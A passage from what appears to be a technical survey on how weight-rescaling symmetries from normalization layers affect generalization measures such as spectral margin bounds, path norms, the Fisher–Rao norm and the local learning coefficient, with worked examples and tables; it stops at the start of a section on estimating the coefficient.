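Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a well-known bound of this kind. It uses the margin of a classifier on an example, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. It also uses the spectral norm ‖A‖_σ of a matrix A, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The network has matrices A₁, …, A_L. A fixed nonlinearity follows each of them, maps zero to zero, and increases the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most ρᵢ. For ReLU, ρᵢ = 1. For all weights and all γ > 0 at once, the test error is at most

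(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖R/(γn))

plus a small term that doesn't depend on the weights. Õ leaves out constants and logarithms, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, and R is the spectral complexity

R = (∏ᵢ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ) · (Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

where ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ.

Multiplying one matrix by α multiplies the product by α and doesn't change the ratios in the sum, so R becomes αR. Without normalization or biases, the logits and all margins are also multiplied by α, so R/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound is valid only if the margin is divided by the weight norms, since otherwise larger weights alone would improve the bound. If a normalization layer follows the matrix, however, the margins don't change, and the complexity term grows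 by a factor of α.

In this example, a network has three matrices, equal to 2, 3 and 1 times the 2 × 2 identity, with RMSNorm after the first and ReLU after the second. We have 50,000 inputs of length 1 and use γ = 1. Each ratio in R is 2, so the sum contributes a factor of about 10.4. If we treat RMSNorm as having ρ₁ = 1, R is 6 × 10.4 ≈ 62.

| Change to the weights | R | Margins | ‖X‖R/(γn), with γ scaled like the margins |
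|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | as before | 0.28 |
| A₁ times 10 | 624 | as before | 2.8 |
| A₁ divided by 10 | 6.2 | as before | 0.028 |
| A₂ times 10, A₃ divided by 10 | 62 | as before | 0.28 |
| A₃ times 10 | 624 | 10 times larger | 0.28 |

Only the two changes to A₁ affect the last column. Growing A₁ makes the bound vacuous. Shrinking it is worse, because the complexity term would become arbitrarily close to zero, and the bound would then guarantee near-perfect test accuracy for a normalized network that had memorized random labels. The theorem doesn't imply this, because ρ₁ = 1 is wrong for RMSNorm.

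Bartlett and colleagues disabled batch normalization and weight decay in their experiments, so the results do not test how normalization's scale symmetry affects their measure. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels, and it kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed the growth. In a normalized network, the growth in ‖w‖ that comes from taking steps perpendicular to w does not increase the margins, so dividing by them would not remove it.

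### The slope of a normalization layer near zero

With ε included, RMSNorm maps a vector a of H summed inputs to a/√(‖a‖²/H + ε). Near zero this is approximately a/√ε, so the Lipschitz constant ρ is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. For vectors with mean zero, the layer normalization formula in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) has the same slope near zero, multiplied by the gains. Twelve normalization layers with ρ ≈ 316 multiply the bound by about 10³⁰.

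Dividing the matrix W in front of the normalization layer by its spectral norm s does not remove the bound's dependence on the scale of W. When ε > 0, the function stays the same only if ε is also divided by s², which changes the layer's slope near zero from 1/√ε to s/√ε. The product of spectral norm and slope is therefore s/√ε both before and after the division.

This also explains why shrinking A₁ doesn't produce a false guarantee. With ρ₁ = 316, the complexity term in the example starts at 88. Dividing A₁ by 1,000 reduces that term to 0.088 but also makes the summed inputs smaller than √ε, so the layer no longer normalizes them fully and all margins fall to about 41% of their original size.

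Measuring the slope at the inputs that occur gives an invariant quantity. For ε = 0, the slope of RMSNorm at a is 1/r, where r = ‖a‖/√H is the root mean square of the summed inputs. The ratio s/r doesn't change when W is rescaled. In the example it is √2 for every input, compared with s/√ε = 632 for the worst case. But the theorem requires a bound on the slope that holds everywhere, so a proof based on s/r would also have to show that new inputs rarely produce summed inputs close to zero.

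### Folding batch normalization into the weights

For batch normalization there is a simpler repair. After training, the layer uses stored values of μᵢ and σᵢ, so it only multiplies and adds constants. One can fold these constants into the weights in front of the layer:

ŵᵢ = gᵢwᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε) and b̂ᵢ = bᵢ − gᵢμᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε)

The folded network has no normalization layers but computes the same function at test time. Multiplying wᵢ by α and rescaling its stored statistics to match leaves ŵᵢ unchanged up to ε. If we treat the toy loss as that of a batch-normalized neuron with two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, σ equals ρ, so folding changes the spectral norm of the weights from ρ to 1 for every ρ.

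Margin bounds hold for all weight settings at once, so they still apply when the folded weights depend on the training data through σᵢ. One can treat the new bias b̂ᵢ as a weight on a constant input. A neuron whose summed input hardly varies over the data gets large folded weights, which is appropriate because its normalized output changes fast with the input.

Folding removes the scale symmetry of batch normalization but not the ReLU rescaling symmetry. It doesn't work for layer normalization or RMSNorm, because these compute σ separately for each input, so no single matrix W/σ reproduces the layer. One can fold the gains into the matrices that follow the layer, which fixes the free scale between the gains and those matrices, but the scale of the matrix before the layer is still arbitrary. Dividing that matrix by a typical σ from the training set gives an invariant number but not a bound.

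### Path norms

A path norm is invariant to the ReLU rescaling that remains after folding. The L1 path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and sums the products over all paths. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves every product unchanged, because each path through the neuron contains one incoming and one outgoing weight.

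The product of layer norms is not invariant to rescaling individual neurons. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons. The first has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of zero, and the second has an incoming weight of zero and an outgoing weight of 1,000. The network's output is always zero and so is its path norm, but the product of its layer norms is a million.

In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extend the path norm to ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, but not to networks with attention. They treat batch normalization as an ordinary linear layer, which has the same effect as folding it into the adjacent weights. The path norm takes one forward pass to compute, using an input of ones, the absolute values of the weights and slightly modified max-pooling neurons. They prove that the expected generalization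 gap is at most a factor times the L1 path norm divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. This factor grows only as the square root of the depth, up to logarithms.

Removing scale symmetries makes the bound well defined, but the resulting values are far too large to be informative. For ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bound would be useful if the path norm were below about 10, but Gonon and colleagues found 1.3 × 10³⁰. For deeper ResNets, the value overflowed 32-bit arithmetic. The L1 path norm sums absolute values as if every path were active at once and no two cancelled. Pruning small weights in 19 rounds reduced the norm to about 10¹⁷, and the pruned network was more accurate than the original through the first 11 rounds.

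*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses a path-based distance between two settings of a network's weights to bound how much the network's outputs can differ. The bound is useful for pruning and for rounding weights to fewer bits.

### Choosing the best point on the orbit

The divergence from the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound also changes under rescaling. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that rescaling a single hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weight w₁ by a large factor λ makes this divergence grow in proportion to λ²w₁².

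They fix this by rescaling the hidden neurons to minimize the divergence. Rescaling preserves the distribution of functions, so the bound remains valid. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the scale factors, and adjusting one neuron at a time converges to the unique minimum. Rouchouse and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks for MNIST and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10. The divergence typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

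The same step also works for scale-invariant weights, for which the smallest norm on the orbit was useless because it is always zero. Let w contain d weights with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each. Multiplying everything by α shrinks or stretches the noise too, and noise much narrower than the prior makes the divergence large. Minimizing over α gives

(d/2) · log(1 + ‖w‖²/(ds²))

The result now depends only on the size of the weights relative to the noise, and no longer on the prior's width. On the toy loss with noise of size 0.1ρ, it is log 51 ≈ 3.9 at every ρ. With noise of a fixed size, it would still depend on ρ, so the noise has to scale with the weights, as in adaptive sharpness.

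### Bounds for transformers

Folding and ReLU path norms don't cover the transformers in current use, and recent bounds for transformers deal with normalization only in part. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) measures each matrix by a Schatten norm, which adds up powers of its singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions). One can choose the power after training, separately for each layer and type of matrix. As the power approaches zero, the sum approaches the rank of the matrix, which doesn't depend on scale. Across a set of small BERT models, quantities derived from the bound grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding norm-based quantities.

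The theorem covers a simplified transformer without residual connections, multiple heads or normalization. Adding normalization would require controlling how approximation errors spread from layer to layer, which the steep slope near zero would affect. The paper also warns that the bounds may be vacuous in practice. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, likewise combine matrix ranks with matrix norms, and only the ranks are unchanged by rescaling.

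Another approach uses the bounded size of a normalized vector instead of the slope of the normalization. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* proves that a final layer normalization or RMSNorm keeps the decoder's input bounded, whatever the weights before it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) bounds the distance between two input distributions after they pass through the network. The bound has one term proportional to their initial distance and another proportional to γ_max, the largest gain. The second term remains even when the two distributions are identical, so the resulting generalization bound can be loose however much data one has. The gains also share a scale symmetry with the matrices applied to their outputs, so the bound is invariant only if its other constants offset the change in γ_max.

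### A norm that normalization empties

The Fisher–Rao norm achieves invariance by a different route. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it by

‖θ‖²_FR = θᵀFθ, with F = E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ]

where θ contains all the weights and ℓ is the loss on one example. Multiplying out gives E[(θ·∇ℓ)²]. The norm therefore measures how fast the loss on an example changes when all weights grow by the same percentage.

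In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output f by α^(L+1). Differentiating at α = 1 gives θ·∇f = (L + 1)f, and therefore

‖θ‖²_FR = (L + 1)² E[⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩²]

The right-hand side depends on the weights only through the network's output. Liang and colleagues conclude that two weight settings of such a network that compute the same function have the same Fisher-Rao norm. For absolute loss and a single output, they also prove that ‖θ‖_FR/(L + 1) is a lower bound on several other norms, including spectral and path norms.

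For a scale-invariant group of weights w, however, Fw = 0, which was already a problem for Riemannian sharpness. Both wᵀFw and the cross terms with other weights are therefore zero, so the group contributes nothing to the norm, whatever function it helps to compute. On the toy loss, the Fisher–Rao norm is constant on each orbit because it is zero everywhere, at every (ρ, 0) and even at points where the output is the opposite of the target.

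Most networks have some weights that are not scale-invariant, so the norm doesn't vanish completely. In a fully batch-normalized ReLU network, the hidden matrices and all gains and shifts except the last set contribute nothing to the norm. The output is proportional to each of the remaining two, the last set and the output matrix, so the factor (L + 1)² becomes 2². If the means and shifts are zero, folding the normalization layers into the weights restores (L + 1)². For nine hidden layers, folding makes the squared norm 25 times larger without changing the function the network computes at test time, so the invariance holds only within one way of writing the network.

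The remaining factor, E[⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩²], measures how confident the predictions are. With cross-entropy and large margins, it shrinks as the output layer's weights grow, just as adaptive sharpness does.

Some papers keep only the diagonal of F, which gives a different measure. Tsuzuku and colleagues consider two parallel ReLU branches whose outputs are summed, and compare splitting a matrix W equally between the branches with putting all of W in one. The function is the same in both cases, but the diagonal version changes by a factor of two. The full norm doesn't change, because θ·∇ℓ sums the contributions of both branches before squaring.

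### Large comparisons of measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set was 2,187 configurations for CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01 and excluded the few that didn't get there. All the networks used batch normalization, which Jiang and colleagues folded into the weights before computing any measure.

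The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap. The middle column averages τ over groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, so a measure that tracks just one hyperparameter is less likely to get a high average.

| Measure | All networks | One hyperparameter varied, average | Only depth varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
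| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The spectral-norm bound ranks about 77% of network pairs in the wrong order. Folding had removed the free scales of batch normalization, so they can't be the cause. Deeper networks in this set had smaller generalization gaps, but the bound's product over layers tends to grow with depth. Dropout also reduced the gap while raising the norms. The factor L + 1 in the Fisher–Rao norm may explain its negative result when only depth varies.

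The path norm did best among the norms. Its overall τ is hardly better than the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure that uses only depth and is otherwise random. But that measure would reach only 0.11 in the middle column, so the path norm does contain information beyond depth.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that this way of scoring measures can hide their failures. They argue for distributional robustness, which requires a measure to work across many experimental settings. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the idea to medical images. Measures based on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, were the least robust, and those based on flatness and paths were the most robust. Many measures still failed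 completely on at least one pair of network groups.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, in the overparameterized setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Making a measure perfectly invariant to weight rescaling doesn't avoid this limit, because the theorem already covers bounds that depend on the function alone. A measure can still be useful for a particular kind of data and training.

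The path norm has since looked less reliable. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of different sizes. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶, while the test error hardly changed.

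Zhang and Louis also expect the path norm to explode under their exponentially growing learning rate, which inflates scale-invariant weights without changing the function. The path norm of the raw weights does explode, but it would stay the same if computed after folding batch normalization into the weights. A reported path norm for a batch-normalized network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed before or after folding.

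Zhang and Louis compared measures by taking pairs of training runs with nearly equal test error and computing the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. Path norms and spectral distances from initialization varied widely, while the number of parameters, as expected, did not vary.

Zhang and Louis favour measures defined on functions, such as the probability P that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. The corresponding bound on the test error depends mainly on log(1/P)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Rescaling a trained network's weights doesn't change this bound, and it correctly ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. But P is the same for every solution that fits the training data, so it can't distinguish between two such solutions with the same architecture. Zhang and Louis estimate P with a Gaussian process, an approximation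 for very wide networks that leaves out feature learning.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) replaces the weight norm with the learning coefficient, whose local version is the LLC. For fully connected ReLU networks, it proves that this coefficient is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, it has 13 parameters, so the coefficient is at most 6.5, even if the trained network has thousands of hidden neurons. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to weights drawn from a distribution that favours low loss, not to the single set of weights that ordinary training produces.

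## The local learning coefficient as defined

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a single trained solution, whereas the learning coefficient in the PAC-Bayes bound for Gibbs posteriors describes a whole model on a given dataset. Norms and curvatures need a correction before they are constant on orbits, but the LLC is already constant under every smooth symmetry. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define it through a volume.

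### From volume to exponent

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, the average loss over the whole data distribution. Take a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball with loss below L(w*) + ε. Here ε is a tolerance on the loss and has nothing to do with the small constant in a normalization layer. As ε goes to zero,

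V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(μ−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number μ is its multiplicity. It is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out.

With a single weight, λ is easy to find:

- For L = w², the low-loss points satisfy |w| < √ε, so V = 2√ε and λ = 1/2.
- For L = w⁴, V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.
- If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, V doesn't shrink at all, and the flat direction contributes 0.

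If the loss is a sum of such terms in different weights, their exponents add, so an ordinary quadratic minimum in d weights has λ = d/2. If the loss is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of their exponents, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. A tie for the smallest exponent raises the multiplicity μ, so w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and μ = 2.

For other losses, one looks for variables u that turn the loss into a single product u₁^k₁ ⋯ uₙ^kₙ, up to a factor that never vanishes. Changing variables also multiplies the volume element by a product u₁^h₁ ⋯ uₙ^hₙ. Under the definition in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the LLC is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives u₁²(1 + u₂²), with volume element |u₁| du₁du₂. Here k₁ = 2 and h₁ = 1, so the LLC is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with d/2. Such variables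 always exist for an analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), but nobody knows how to find them for a large network.

Lau and colleagues also explain the LLC in bits. Locating the low-loss set inside the ball takes log₂(Vol(ball)/V(ε)) bits, and halving the tolerance ε when it is small adds about λ bits. The LLC is therefore the rate at which the count grows as the tolerance shrinks, whereas Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the bits at one fixed tolerance.

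At a quadratic minimum with Hessian H, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√det H. The curvature affects only the constant c, so two such minima have the same LLC however sharp they are. The LLC can distinguish two solutions of one architecture only if the loss around them is degenerate in different ways.

### The link to Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on n examples. The probability it then gives to the ball is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL(w)) over the ball. Points whose loss exceeds L(w*) by much more than 1/n add almost nothing, so the integral is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) · V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm, the free energy, is therefore about

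nL(w*) + λ log n

The learner favours regions of low free energy, so it trades loss against the LLC. Suppose solution A has λ = 100, while solution B has λ = 50 and a loss 0.01 higher. If we neglect smaller terms, B's higher loss adds 0.01n to its free energy, and A's higher LLC adds 50 log n to its own. At n = 10,000 these additions are 100 and 461, so the learner favours B. At n = 100,000 they are 1,000 and 576, so it favours A.

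SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and this argument doesn't carry over to it automatically. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a result that doesn't depend on the training method. They count how many loss functions one needs so that every weight setting near a global minimum has a loss function within distance τ of one of them. The smaller this number, the smaller the possible gap between training and test loss. For every τ above some positive threshold τ₀, they find that the number is at most

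(1 + C/(τ − τ₀))^(2λ)

Unlike most such bounds, this one doesn't explicitly include the number of weights. But the theorem only shows that suitable constants C and τ₀ exist, and it doesn't cover distances below τ₀.

### Why rescaling leaves the exponent alone

Lau and colleagues prove invariance for any smooth change of variables φ with a smooth inverse, provided that φ preserves the loss. The proof takes three steps:

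1. φ maps the low-loss points around w* onto the low-loss points around φ(w*). By the change-of-variables formula, the new volume Ṽ(ε) is the integral of |det Dφ| over the old low-loss set, where Dφ is the matrix of derivatives of φ.
2. On a small enough ball, |det Dφ| lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Hence c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).
3. A bounded factor can't change the power of ε, or the power of the logarithm, so λ and μ are the same at both points.

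If φ(w) = αw rescales k scale-invariant weights, its Jacobian determinant is αᵏ everywhere. With k = 1,000 and α = 10, the volume grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This raises the whole curve of log V against log ε by about 2,303 but doesn't change its slope, which approaches λ. ReLU rescaling, the matrix symmetries of attention and permutations of neurons are also smooth and invertible, so the same proof covers them.

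On the toy loss, the points with loss below ε form a wedge around the first axis with a half-angle of about √(2ε). Inside a disc of radius b < ρ around (ρ, 0), the wedge has area

V(ε) ≈ 4√2 · ρb · √ε

so λ = 1/2 for every ρ. The volume itself does depend on ρ. The table gives the exact area for b = 0.05.

| Tolerance ε | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00278 | 0.00785 | 0.00785 |
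| 10⁻⁴ | 0.000283 | 0.00279 | 0.00785 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000283 | 0.000283 | 0.00279 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000283 | 0.0000283 | 0.000283 |

Once the tolerance is small enough, dividing it by 100 divides the area by 10 in every column, so the exponent is 1/2. At larger tolerances the wedge contains the entire disc, whose area is 0.00785. For ρ = 10 it still does at ε = 10⁻⁴, so someone who compared only the first two rows would conclude that λ is 0 there and about 1/2 at ρ = 0.1. The power law holds below a tolerance of about b²/(2ρ²), which depends on the scale of the weights even though the exponent doesn't. This dependence matters for estimating the LLC in practice, because any estimate has to use a finite tolerance.

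### Where the definition needs care

Without the ball, V(ε) on the toy loss would be infinite for every ε, because the wedge never ends. This is Dinh and colleagues' objection to measuring the volume of a connected low-loss region. The learning coefficient of a whole model is defined without a small ball, so the theory assumes a bounded set of allowed weights to limit the volume. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, points out that rescaling orbits always reach the boundary of such a set. If the only unusually degenerate solutions lie on that boundary, the coefficient depends on the boundary's shape.

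The ball must also stay away from w = 0, because the theory requires an analytic loss. The toy loss takes every value from 0 to 2 arbitrarily close to the origin, so it isn't continuous there, but it is analytic everywhere else. ReLU networks can violate the analyticity requirement with or without normalization, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

Normalization layers add a small constant under the square root, which removes the discontinuity. The toy loss then has no minimum on the ray, so strictly speaking (1, 0) has no LLC. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, however, the loss along the ray changes by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ between (1, 0) and the edge of a disc of radius 0.05, so the volume still follows the exponent 1/2 for tolerances well above that change. In a real network, the limit ε → 0 therefore has to be read as tolerances that are small but not arbitrarily small.

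The free-energy formula also requires that no equally good point in the ball have a lower LLC than w*. A scale symmetry can't violate this condition, because the LLC is the same along an orbit. In addition, all best-fitting weight settings must make the same predictions, and the variance of the loss differences between weight settings must be small relative to their mean. The last two conditions hold when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether they are reasonable for real data.

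### What flat directions do to the value

Moving along an orbit doesn't change the LLC, but the orbit's existence affects its value. Without normalization, the toy loss would be ½‖w − (1, 0)‖², an ordinary quadratic with λ = 1. Normalization makes one of the two directions flat and lowers λ to 1/2. Adding a learned gain g, so that the output is g · w/‖w‖, brings λ back to 1 because the loss is now flat in one of three directions and quadratic in the other two.

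Graziani proves the general rule for polynomial networks, in which the activation function raises its input to a fixed power. Near suitable weights one can choose coordinates (a, z) such that a runs along the orbit and the function depends only on z. If every change in z changes the function to first order, then

λ = ½ (number of weights − dimension of the symmetry group)

Each independent flat direction thus lowers λ by 1/2 relative to half the number of weights. By this count, the free scales of a batch-normalized layer with 1,000 neurons lower λ by 500. Comparing the LLC of a normalized network with that of an unnormalized one would include such offsets, partly canceled by the normalization layers' gain parameters. Two checkpoints of the same network have the same scale symmetries, so the offset cancels when one LLC is subtracted from the other, as long as the checkpoints' orbits have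 the same dimension.

The rule fails at weights where the function becomes insensitive to some change in z. Graziani's simplest example has two weights and computes b·aᵖxᵖ. With p = 2 and a target of zero, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴. The weights (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both compute the zero function. Near (1, 0) the loss is quadratic in b, so λ = 1/2. Near (0, 1) it is quartic in a, so λ = 1/4. The network's symmetry, which multiplies a by t and divides b by t², doesn't connect the two points. So two weight settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs if no symmetry connects them, even though the LLC is constant on each orbit.

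### Exact values for an attention head

In attention, the offset itself depends on the solution. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, study a transformer that operates on graphs, in which all weights are frozen except the query and key matrices of one head. Both matrices have size D × h, where D is the width of the model and h is the width of the head. The network learns to reproduce the attention pattern of a teacher with the same architecture, whose product W_Q W_Kᵀ has rank r. If every change in this product changes the attention pattern detectably, the LLC is

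λ = ½ [ r(2D − r) + (D − r)(h − r) − ⌊(h − r)²/4⌋ ]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 1 if h − r is even and 2 if it is odd. At full rank, r = h, the formula reduces to (2Dh − h²)/2, which is half the number of weights minus half the dimension h² of the group of invertible matrices. The table works it out for D = 768 and h = 64, which gives the head 98,304 trainable weights.

| Rank r | Dimension of the orbit | Half the Hessian rank | LLC |
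|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 47,104 | 47,104 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 24,064 | 35,712 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24,064 |

Subtracting the dimension of the whole group would give 47,104 at every rank. At lower ranks, some invertible matrices no longer move the weights, so the orbit is smaller and there are fewer flat directions to subtract. That alone would raise the value to 47,616 at rank 32, but the LLC there is well below 47,104 because the loss rises only at fourth order in many other directions. Those directions add nothing to the Hessian rank. Muta and Imaizumi prove that half the Hessian rank is at most the LLC at a local minimum, and at rank 32 it is about a third lower.

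In this example, the LLC meets two of the requirements for a complexity measure. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that it is the same at every point the matrix symmetry can reach from their reference solution, and it distinguishes heads whose products have different ranks. Their formula for r < h applies to solutions in which the unused columns of both matrices are zero. The LLC is still unknown for other pairs of matrices that have the same product but nonzero unused columns. Varadarajan and colleagues did not compare their exact values with sampling-based estimates.

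### Layer normalization and the next layer

A normalization layer can also create flat directions in the weights that come after it. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) considers a single linear layer Wx with m outputs and D inputs, trained with squared loss to copy a teacher of the same form. If the inputs span only s of the D dimensions, each row of W can change in D − s directions without affecting any output. The loss is quadratic in the other ms directions, so λ = ms/2.

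Layer normalization subtracts the mean, so without learned gains and shifts the entries of its output add up to zero and its outputs span only D − 1 dimensions. This lowers the LLC of the next layer, which has D inputs and m outputs, by m/2. RMSNorm places its outputs on a sphere, which spans all D dimensions, so the LLC stays at mD/2. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the difference is 384 out of 294,912, or 0.13%.

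Softmax outputs sum to one instead of zero, so they lie on a plane that does not pass through the origin, and they still span all D dimensions. This constraint therefore creates no flat directions in a linear layer without a bias. If the layer has a bias, adding the same number to every entry of a row of W and subtracting it from that row's bias leaves the layer's output unchanged. This again makes m directions flat and lowers the local learning coefficient by m/2. The same reasoning applies to layer normalization when its learned shift moves the plane containing its outputs off the origin.

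Chun tested these predictions with estimates from SGLD, a sampler that adds noise to gradient steps, using 2,000 inputs and taking the median of five random seeds. With m = 4, layer normalization caused a drop of about 2.0 for input widths from 6 to 18, as predicted, and RMSNorm caused almost none. For softmax-like inputs, the drop was 2.26 with a bias (predicted 2) and −0.24 without one (predicted 0).

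Another experiment placed the inputs on different surfaces, with D = 5 and m = 4. The estimate was 12.05 for unrestricted inputs, between 11.90 and 12.11 for three curved surfaces, and 9.94 for a flat plane through the origin. Chun concludes that any curvature is enough to preserve the LLC. This follows from the theorem, because a curved surface with one dimension fewer than the space doesn't fit into a plane. The estimates reproduced the predicted drop of 2, but both were about 2 above the exact values of 10 and 8. Differences between estimates are evidently more reliable here than the estimates themselves, since the softmax experiment gave 10.38 for what should be the same unrestricted case.

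The exact LLC and its estimate differ when the plane is slightly bent. Chun added a bump of height A to the flat plane. In theory, any A above zero restores the full LLC. With a wide bump, the estimate rose gradually from 9.94 at A = 0.01 to 11.71 at A = 2. With a narrow bump, which few inputs reached, it was only 10.27 at A = 2. The sampler can't distinguish a nearly flat direction from an exactly flat one.

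The estimator failed in two cases. At m = 10, the measured drop was 3.68 ± 2.07 instead of 5, with some seeds near 3 and others between 7 and 8. The estimator also failed with layer normalization after the linear layer, the only configuration in which the trained weights are scale-invariant. For softmax-like inputs, Chun conjectures a drop of m/2 = 2 in this configuration also, but the measured value was −0.92 ± 0.86.

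The conjecture is probably wrong. If a change to W adds a vector c to every output, layer normalization cancels it only when all entries of c are equal. This leaves one flat direction instead of m, and that direction is flat for unrestricted inputs too. The drop should therefore be 0 for a typical teacher, which is closer to the measurement, but the measurement is too noisy to be conclusive.

Chun proves the drop of m/2 only for single linear layers. The flat directions still exist in a deep network, because a change to W that doesn't affect any of its outputs can't affect anything later in the network. But it is still a conjecture that each such layer's LLC, with all other weights frozen, falls by exactly m/2.

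### The same function in a different model

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. His counterexample is a 15-parameter model that represents degree-four polynomials. It satisfies the theory's assumptions but favours a function that most people would consider the less plausible guess. In the discussion of that work, he calls it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low learning coefficient, since the same function can have a high one in another architecture.

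Lau and colleagues accept the premise. They describe the LLC as a measure of how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, and not of how complex the function is in itself. They give an even starker example, with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the squared error relative to f₁ is quadratic in 1 − w, so f₁ has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 the squared error relative to f₂ is proportional to w¹⁶, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16 and counts as less complex than f₁.

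This is consistent with the invariance theorem. Substituting v = w⁸ gives a model with the same functions, in which both have λ = 1/2. But the inverse, w = v^(1/8), is not smooth at zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to this change of variables. The symmetries of normalization layers satisfy the theorem's condition away from w = 0, but a switch to a different architecture generally doesn't, even if both architectures can represent the same functions.

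Lau and colleagues consider their example contrived. They suggest that the weights of a neural network work more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions, so the LLC might be partly independent of the model. They offer this as a direction for research and have no proof. Skalse also expects low learning coefficients to go with simple functions in neural networks, but he objects that this would follow from how the networks map weights to functions, which the general theory does not specify.

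## The local learning coefficient as estimated

The exact LLC is constant on every orbit, but for a large network researchers have to estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones. The sampler's settings for how far and how fast it may move refer to distances in the raw weights.

### How the estimator works

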